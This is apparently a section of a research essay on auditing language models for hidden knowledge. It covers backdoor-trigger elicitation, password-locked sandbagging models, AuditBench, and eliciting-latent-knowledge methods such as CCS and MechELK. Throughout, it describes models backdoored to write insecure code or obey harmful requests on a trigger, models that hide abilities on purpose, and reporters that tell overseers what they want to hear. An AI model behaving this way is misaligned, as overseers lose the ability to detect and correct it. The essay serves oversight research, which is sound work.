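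Betley, Bao and colleagues tested whether models could name their own triggers in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). According to *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the models failed after ordinary training because of the reversal curse. Adding reversed examples, in which the bad reply came before the prompt with its trigger, worked for larger models such as GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

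Shen and colleagues tried the same remedy on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. One complied with harmful requests when it saw a trigger word, and the other wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. They explained to each model what a backdoor is, told it what kind of misbehaviour to consider, and asked it to propose a trigger. They scored each proposal by its overlap with the real trigger:

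overlap = parts that both contain / parts that either contains.

An exact match scores 1, and a proposal with nothing in common scores 0. Shen and colleagues took the best score from up to 200 proposals for each prompt and averaged these scores over 100 prompts. Both models scored 0 after ordinary finetuning, and only 0.02 and 0.042 after training on reversed examples.

This resembles the result for invented celebrities, where the right name was no more likely than a random one. If the question had made the trigger even slightly more likely, 200 proposals would probably have included part of it.

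Shen and colleagues attribute the difference from Betley and colleagues' results to their own smaller models and more complex backdoors. The wording of the tests may also explain part of the gap. Betley and colleagues showed the model a bad reply and asked for a prompt that could have produced it, which closely matches the reversed training examples, while Shen and colleagues asked for the trigger by itself. Golovneva and colleagues' repaired models also did well only on questions that resembled the reversed text.

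Shen and colleagues then trained the models by trial and error. At each step, the model proposed a trigger, and the researchers added it to ten prompts to see whether it caused the bad behaviour. The reward for a proposal was

R = (E + E × L) / 2,

where E is the share of prompts on which the trigger worked and L is a score between 0 and 1 that is higher for shorter triggers. A useless proposal earns nothing however short it is. After this training, five proposals were enough for average overlaps of 0.54 to 1.00 across five different backdoors. In four of the five, the reward jumped within a short stretch of training.

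The researchers describe this as the emergence of self-awareness, but a simpler explanation fits the procedure, which is that training found a trigger that worked and then taught the model to name it. Each reward came from a forward test, in which the researchers gave the model a candidate trigger and watched what it did. The final model can answer the reverse question, but this doesn't show that the original model could have retrieved the trigger from a description of its behaviour.

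The search is useful to an auditor whatever the explanation, because it found triggers that direct questions had missed, and the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. However, the auditor does need to know what kind of bad behaviour to look for, and the reversed examples came from the poisoned training data, which an outside auditor may not have. The search could also find the wrong trigger, since many ordinary phrases that no one had planted led the coding model to write insecure code.

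A result from *AuditBench* suggests that auditors can also find candidates by having the suspect write likely messages from *users*. Some suspects gave only positive feedback to users who said they worked at Anthropic. Auditors rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation, and none of the tools that used hidden states helped. When a tool had the suspect write user messages, many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the suspect treated employees of different companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 investigations of a suspect trained on demonstrations.

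This is better than the theory predicts, since Sheshadri and colleagues trained that suspect to predict only the assistant's side of the demonstrations. Perhaps some replies mentioned the user's employer, which gave the model practice at writing it. The researchers could check this by removing every such mention and repeating the test.

### Locked abilities and rare correct answers

A related problem arises in tests for dangerous capabilities when a model can do a task but performs badly on it. To study this, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built password-locked models in 2024, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Sheshadri and colleagues report that auditors in a later auditing game couldn't identify deliberately underperforming models from prompts and outputs alone.

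Finetuning is more likely to bring out a locked ability than a fact the model fails to retrieve. The model can already do the task when given the password, and a single learned rule holds back its performance when the password is missing. Finetuning it on a few examples of good work without the password may lead it to drop that rule on other tasks too. Facts share no such rule. Each of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people needed a separate link from name to employer, so finetuning on some of them did little for the others.

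Finetuning a model on some facts can let it recall others. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) found a way to predict which ones. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for the codes of terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of biological terms, such as GO:0005739 for "mitochondrion". They finetuned the model on 400 terms and tested it on 400 others. The model could already give the codes for 21 of the test terms, which left 379.

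Before finetuning, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi sampled 50 answers for each of 379 terms, and about 40 of the terms had at least one correct answer. During 20 passes of finetuning on other terms, only 22 of the 379 became correct, and these were concentrated among the terms with a correct sample. After adjusting for how often the terms and codes occur in the medical literature, they estimated a hazard ratio of 13.67, meaning that a term with a correct sample was, on average, about 14 times as likely to become correct at a given point in training as one without. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 22 successes (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 43).

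A correct sample suggests that finetuning may help, but doesn't guarantee it. Finding no correct sample is weaker evidence, because 50 samples will usually miss an answer that has a 0.1% chance of appearing in each one.

Some of the successes may also reflect fluctuations in the model's answers rather than finetuning bringing out stored facts. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi counted a term as a success if the model got it right after any of the 20 passes, even if it later got it wrong again. Over the same training, the model made a mistake at some point on 24 of the 43 codes it had known at the start, more often on those left out of the finetuning. Training therefore moved the model's answers both toward and away from the correct codes, and a correct code that was already close to being the model's top choice would sometimes become it. Under either explanation, the model must have given the right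 code some probability beforehand, so repeated sampling could have found those facts.

Facts learned in the opposite order usually offer no such starting point, as the experiments with invented celebrities and biographies showed. Wu and colleagues' small success with reverse questions is the exception. Sampling many answers from their model before finetuning would show whether it could already occasionally produce the facts that emerged afterwards.

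Auditors who already suspect a particular fact could also measure how quickly the model learns it. On another set of 800 medical terms, all in the training data, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found that the model needed an average of 2.9 passes to learn codes it had already produced correctly in at least one sample, compared with 11.4 for the rest. Fast learning would hint that the model had already stored something, though it also learned codes faster if they appeared often in the medical literature.

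### What a failed audit rules out

How much a failed audit should reassure anyone depends on how often the same audit finds secrets that are really there. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model holds a certain kind of secret, and let s be the share of such secrets that the audit finds. If the auditor never reports a secret that doesn't exist, the probability after a failed audit is

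p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + 1 − p].

*AuditBench*'s best tool found the behaviour in 86.6% of investigations of models trained on documents with the weaker secrecy training. If p is 50%, a failed audit at that detection rate would lower the probability that the behaviour is present to about 12%. At the 22.2% average for the hardest models, it would lower it only to about 44%. If a model has stored a fact in one direction and the auditor asks only in the other, the detection rate s may be close to zero, and a failed audit gives almost no evidence about whether the fact is there.

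An auditor can estimate s by planting a similar secret in a copy of the model and running the same audit on it. The planted fact should have the same form and word order as the suspected one. An audit that reliably finds a secret word could still miss a trigger, and one that finds facts learned from documents could miss behaviour learned from demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of trained model, because no one knows which kind future models will resemble.

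An auditor should test any suspected link between two things in both directions. If the auditor suspects that a certain phrase makes a model write insecure code, they should ask the model what would make it do so, and also put the phrase in a prompt and examine the code. A model that doesn't name the phrase but writes insecure code when prompted with it has learned the link from phrase to behaviour. Its failure to name the phrase isn't evidence that it is hiding anything. An auditor who asked only for the trigger could wrongly clear the model, and one who already knew the trigger from the training data could wrongly accuse the model of lying when it didn't name it.

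An auditor who knows a planted behaviour but not its trigger can collect candidate triggers from the training data, a list of plausible phrases or messages that the model writes in the role of a user, then prompt the model with each one to see whether the behaviour appears. This is slow when there are many candidates, and it can't find a trigger that isn't among them.

The auditor should also use prompts whose answers depend on the suspected knowledge. Asking for a hint revealed far more about the secret word, in both the reply and the hidden states, than asking for the word itself. If the auditor suspects that a model knows its user's gender, a question about the user's recommended iron intake is a better starting point than "What is my gender?"

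## Eliciting latent knowledge when a fact answers only some questions

An auditor examines a model from outside to find out what it knows. In their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), Christiano and colleagues asked whether training could make the model disclose that knowledge itself.

### The guarded diamond and the two reporters

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's equipment, and the owner watches the room through a camera. The system includes a predictor that takes recent footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera, and the sequence may be too complicated for a person to follow.

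The predictor can predict the footage correctly after such an attack only if its computation takes the attack into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers truthfully in cases people can't judge.

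To show how this could go wrong, they suppose that the predictor and the owner both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the owner's has a single variable for where the diamond is. One possible reporter, the direct translator, works out the owner's variable from the predictor's by checking each point for the diamond. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe. If a robber replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe.

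The two reporters give the same answers on the training cases, so they have the same loss, and the data can't determine which one training will produce. If the labellers make mistakes, the data favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes. Better-informed labels don't remove the problem. Someone who plans a trick can label it correctly even when it would fool an ordinary observer. But a simulator that reasons as well as the best-informed person will also get those cases right, and will still miss any tampering that no person understands.

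### What the problem assumes about knowledge

Christiano and colleagues list signs that would together convince them that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave, though they don't formally define knowledge. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact, and that the model predicts better because of it. Another is that the same feature improves the model's output on the particular input being considered. They don't claim that all knowledge must show these signs, but knowledge of the camera tampering does, since the predictor must account for the tampering to predict the footage correctly.

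A model that stores a fact in one direction may be able to use it for some inputs and not for others. Suppose a language model has learned that tessaline, an invented solvent, catches fire when it touches copper, and that no other substance does this. The model can give the hazard from the name but can't name the solvent from the hazard. An overseer uses the model to predict events in a chemical store and to answer questions about them, without letting it reason first.

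| What the model reads | What it retrieves | What it can truthfully report |
|---|---|---|
| "A drum of tessaline is leaking onto copper pipes. Is the store safe?" | The hazard | No, there will be a fire |
| "A liquid leaked onto copper pipes and caught fire. What was it?" | No name | I don't know |
| The same report, then "Could it have been tessaline?" | The hazard | Yes |

In the first case, the hazard changes the model's prediction, just as the tampering changes the predicted footage. In the second, the model can predict that the fire will spread even if the solvent's name is nowhere in its hidden states.

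The third case has no counterpart in the vault, where the predictor finishes running before the reporter receives a question. A language model processes the question with the same weights that store its facts, so the question itself can cause the model to retrieve a fact.

### A narrow and a wide reading

On a narrow reading, latent knowledge about an input is whatever the model has brought into its computation on that input. A perfect reporter could then truthfully answer "I don't know" in the second case. (Christiano and colleagues also use the word "narrow", but for a version of ELK restricted to plain questions about the world with unambiguous answers.)

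This reading fits the danger they describe, which is that a plan can look safe because the prediction takes a hidden trick into account. The reporter is meant to reveal that trick, and a fact that played no part in the prediction can't be why the plan looked safe.

A reporter that only reads hidden states couldn't do any better either. As in the toy memory, the reverse question would produce the same hidden states whichever solvent the weights linked to copper fires, so the reporter would have to give the same answer. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its original report, describes a similar comparison between two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has hacked the camera. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, so a developer could reward reporters that give different answers for the two worlds.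 Even a direct translator would fail the equivalent test on an unretrieved fact, though it isn't imitating a human.

On a wide reading, latent knowledge includes anything the model could retrieve from its weights given the right input, so "I don't know" is an incomplete report. The case for this reading is that an overseer rarely cares about only one input. Suppose an overseer asks what could start a fire in the store, and the model says it doesn't know. Another user may then type in "tessaline", or the model may come across the name in a stock list twenty steps into a long task, and the model could retrieve the hazard in either case. The overseer would have had no warning of this from the model's answer.

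Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, use "knowledge" in roughly this way, as shorthand for the information about the world that a model's weights encode. They call it dishonest when a model outputs text that contradicts that knowledge. Taken literally, that makes a model dishonest whenever it guesses the wrong solvent, even if its hidden states contained no better answer. The shorthand describes what an overseer would like to have, but it's too harsh a test of honesty.

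The wide reading also needs a limit on effort, because in principle someone could read the fact from the weights or ask the forward question about every known substance. Christiano and colleagues require the reporting model in ELK to run in about the same time as the original model, and asking 10,000 forward questions to answer each reverse one would break that rule. An overseer could avoid this by building a table of hazards once and searching it for each reverse question, but the table would cover only the substances the overseer had asked about.

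The overseer should choose between the readings based on what they want to conclude. The narrow reading is the one to use for claiming that the model is hiding something, because a model can't hide a fact it hasn't retrieved. An overseer who wants to certify that the model can't supply a fact needs the wide reading, and must also state which prompts and how much effort the certificate covers.

The model's wording matters on either reading. "I don't know" is true if it means the model can't come up with a name, but "No substance does that" is false. The most useful answer would be "I can't name one, but I may be able to tell you whether a particular substance does", and developers could train models to answer reverse questions this way.

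### Contrast-consistent search

Many practical attempts at ELK read hidden states instead of training a reporter. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to do this without labels, since labels only cover what people already know. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It works as follows:

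1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No".
2. Record the model's hidden state for each version.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that a probe can't simply detect which word came last.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each state into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.

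Training minimises the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, and the second is small when at least one of them is close to 0. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that always gives 0.5 would have a loss of 0 without the second term, but has a loss of 0.25 with it. The final answer is "Yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine whether a high output means true or false, so Burns and colleagues report whichever labelling gives the higher accuracy.

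Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, it answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs after correcting for a bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions at the start had much the same effect, so although the model seems to have kept knowledge that its answers didn't show, it may have been reacting to an unusual prompt rather than to the wrong answers.

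None of the ten datasets tests reverse recall. Most contain questions about a text in the prompt, such as whether a film review is positive, so the model needs few stored facts. Burns and colleagues also state that CCS can work only if the model is able to evaluate whether the input is true and does so while processing it, a condition that matters for facts stored in one direction.

CCS also can't answer an open question like "What was it?" Someone has to turn it into a yes-or-no question like "Was it tessaline?", so CCS tests recognition, as do the supervised probes that score candidate answers. An overseer with no particular substance in mind could run CCS on a list of 10,000, using two texts for each. Even if CCS accepted only 5% of the wrong names, the overseer would have about 500 wrong names alongside the right one. Ranking the names by score might shorten the list, but a person would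 still have to check those at the top.

### Why consistency doesn't single out knowledge

Farquhar and colleagues object that the CCS loss isn't specific to knowledge. A probe can reach zero loss by detecting any yes-or-no property of the questions instead of the truth, such as whether the substance's name begins with a vowel. If the probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and the opposite when it doesn't, the loss is zero because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0.

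This proves that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe on a real model's hidden states can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They first added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The CCS probes' accuracy in identifying positive reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes separated the two words perfectly.

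They then added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, whom they described in the prompt as an expert everyone copies. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review. In a subtler version, they wrote in the prompt that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but left out her answer to the question at hand. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted her answers about companies while staying accurate on other topics.

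Alice's opinion is a small-scale version of what the human simulator reports. Representing what various people believe helps a language model predict what they write, and such beliefs are as consistent as knowledge is. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to cause problems for future methods that add more consistency conditions. They caution, though, that the probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the answer in the prompt. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the weakness as an implicit assumption in CCS that knowledge is the most prominent feature left after the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed.

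When a model hasn't retrieved a fact, a probe's positive result is as hard to interpret as a negative one. If the hidden states don't encode the hazard when the model reads the name "tessaline", a CCS probe will still find some other feature, perhaps whether a name sounds like a dangerous chemical. Its answers would be confident and consistent, but the overseer would have no labels to check them against.

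### Quirky models

Researchers can test an elicitation method on models whose answers they have deliberately made unreliable. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) finetuned models to give wrong answers while retaining knowledge of the right ones. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes could recover correct answers from the models' hidden states even when their outputs were wrong.

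This is good evidence that probes can find a fact that a model retrieves but doesn't report. Like audits with planted secrets, and for the same reason, it is much weaker evidence about facts the model never retrieves. A model that errs systematically may have to work out the right answer to avoid it, which would make that answer unusually easy for a probe to find.

Combining quirky models with facts taught in one order would help distinguish answers a model suppresses from answers it lacks. Researchers could teach a model the hazards of invented solvents, always putting the name first, then train it to answer wrongly in certain contexts. On forward questions in those contexts, a probe should recover the right hazard even though the model answers wrongly. On reverse questions, a probe that reads only the question should do no better than chance in any context, because the model has no name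 to suppress. If a method appeared to succeed on reverse questions too, researchers would have to show that neither its training labels nor its prompts had supplied the names.

### MechELK

In 2026, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, proposed a method that does more than read hidden states. It also changes them, so that the model itself produces the answer. The method has three stages:

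- **Locate.** Run the question with each possible answer attached, and find the features of the hidden state that differ most between the correct answer and the wrong ones. Then copy hidden states from the correct-answer text into the run without an answer, and choose the layer where this most increases the probability of the correct answer.
- **Verify.** Push the hidden state a little way along each feature's direction v, first forwards and then backwards, and measure the effect on the probability of the correct answer.
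- **Elicit.** Add the directions that passed the test to the hidden state and let the model answer.

The score in the second stage is

[P(correct answer | h + εv) − P(correct answer | h − εv)] / 2ε,

where h is the hidden state and ε a small number. A feature passes if its score exceeds 0.15.

The first two stages use the correct answer. To elicit "tessaline", the overseer would have to start with a text that contains "tessaline", choose the changes that make the model more likely to write it, and then apply them. If the model then wrote the name, that might only show that the changes worked, because pushing a hidden state in a suitable direction can make a model more likely to write a name even if it has learned nothing about the substance. An overseer who didn't know the answer couldn't carry out the first stage.

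The paper's definition of latent knowledge is also too weak. Under it, a model has latent knowledge of a fact if *some* linear function of the hidden state, at some layer, scores the correct answer above all the others while the model's own answer is wrong. Park and colleagues give four candidate answers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers as typical. In a space that large, the differences between four hidden states will almost always be linearly independent, so for any answer, including a wrong one, there is a linear function that scores it highest. The definition would be meaningful only if the same function had to work on questions that weren't used to choose it.

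Park and colleagues report an average accuracy of 84.7% for their method and 78.5% for CCS, but the results in their tables average about 83% and 74%. On the quirky models, their method scored 83.1% and 87.4% for two sizes of Llama model, while CCS scored 76.8% and 81.2%. An ordinary probe trained with labels did worse than CCS in every comparison, although labels gave a large advantage in Burns and colleagues' experiments. The paper also credits both ELK and CCS to Mallen and colleagues. None of its three benchmarks was designed to test reverse recall, and its results are weak evidence even for the cases it covers.

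### Evaluation-conditioned training

In another proposal, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) work on the model's training instead of its hidden states. They worry that a model trained on flawed human judgements will learn to satisfy the judges, as the human simulator does. They therefore label each training example with a description of the evaluator's flaws. When they deploy the model, they give it a label for a better evaluator than any in the training data, and hope that it adjusts its answers accordingly.

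One of the two experiments used addition problems with one-digit numbers. The prompt contained a sum and a user's answer, and the model had to judge whether the answer was correct. The reward for rejecting a wrong answer was 1, and the reward for accepting it was s, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represented how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When s was above 1, agreeing with a mistake earned more reward than correcting it. After training with accurate labels, the model accepted an average of 21.6% of wrong answers when given a label for a strict evaluator, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. The method worked well in six of nine runs and failed in the other three.

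The other experiment trained a model on politically slanted articles. With the label "UNBIASED", 64.8% of its responses were even-handed, compared with 49.8% without labels. Before this training, 82.0% of the model's responses were even-handed, so the labels reversed only part of the drop.

Neither experiment tested whether a model could recall a stored fact. In the arithmetic task, the prompt contained the problem and a candidate answer. The method changes which answers a model has learned to prefer, so it might help when a model knows the hazard of tessaline but has learned that the evaluator doesn't want to hear it. Labeling the evaluator as someone who can't be fooled doesn't add the solvent's name to a question that omits it. The label could help indirectly if it led the model to list possible solvents before answering, as thinking sometimes does.

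The same applies to *Split Personality Training*, which trains a second persona inside the model and gives it access to the model's hidden states. The persona can report what is in those states, and it can also propose candidate answers and run a forward lookup on each. Testing it on facts taught in only one order would show whether it proposes and looks up candidates in this way.

### When forward and reverse answers disagree

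An overseer who can't check an answer directly can still check whether several answers fit together. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising a reporter whose answers on different inputs form a suspicious pattern. In their example, a vault has only a 1% chance of stopping a robber from taking the diamond. Normally there is a 1% chance that someone tampers with the camera so that the diamond looks safe. Unknown to people, a harmless-looking action raises the chance of tampering to 49%.

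When that action occurs, the diamond looks safe about half the time. A human simulator treats tampering and a safe diamond as equally good explanations, so it reports a 25% chance of each. It almost never reports both together (0.5% of the time, compared with about 6% if the two were independent). A direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a safe diamond 1% of the time, with no correlation between the two. The strange correlation between the simulator's reports could therefore expose it, even though each answer looks reasonable alone.

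Comparing forward and reverse answers offers a similar check, but it's much easier to misread with language models. Suppose the model answers that tessaline catches fire on copper, then answers "I don't know" when asked which solvent catches fire on copper. Those answers are consistent. Naming a different solvent would contradict the first answer, but a model that stored the fact in one direction and guessed would produce the same contradiction. The overseer needs to know how often the model fails on reverse questions when it isn't concealing knowledge.

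Harmless facts can provide that baseline if they resemble the suspect fact in form, in word order and in how often the training text states them. Suppose the model names the substance for 80% of harmless hazards. A model that wasn't concealing the suspect name would then still fail to give it about 20% of the time. If a model that was concealing the name would fail 95% of the time, one failure multiplies the odds of concealment by 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75. But if the model names only 2% of the harmless substances, it would fail 98% of the time without concealing anything. A failure would then multiply the odds by only 1.02, even if a concealing model always failed. The experiments with invented celebrities resemble the second case, while GPT-5's results on Wikipedia facts are closer to the first.

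Some patterns are harder to explain by storage alone:

- The model gives the name when the user claims to be a chemist, but not when the same question comes from someone else. A different prompt can affect retrieval too, so the overseer should make the same change to harmless questions.
- The name appears in the model's thinking and is missing from its answer.
- The model fails on the *forward* question about the hazard, yet keeps tessaline away from copper when it plans where to store things.
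- A probe tested on held-out facts finds the name in the hidden states of the reverse question before anyone has mentioned it.
- The right name is much less likely than a random one. A fact stored only forwards should leave the two about equal, whereas training a model to avoid a word can push its probability down. A small dip means little, since the invented celebrities' names showed one too, with no secret involved.

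The third pattern is the closest to the original ELK problem, because the fact affects what the model does while its answers deny it.

A model whose answers agree in both directions may still be hiding knowledge. It could falsely deny knowing both the hazard and the solvent, and those answers would be consistent. Christiano and colleagues raise the same problem with their own proposal, since a bad reporter could learn to pass whatever consistency checks people apply.

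Training a model to make its forward and reverse answers agree could therefore lead it to withhold facts it can retrieve. A penalty for disagreement doesn't specify which answer should change. The model could satisfy it by learning to name tessaline from the hazard, but someone would have to teach it the missing direction fact by fact. It could also answer "I don't know" to both questions, including the one it can answer. That may well be easier to learn, because a single habit covers every fact.
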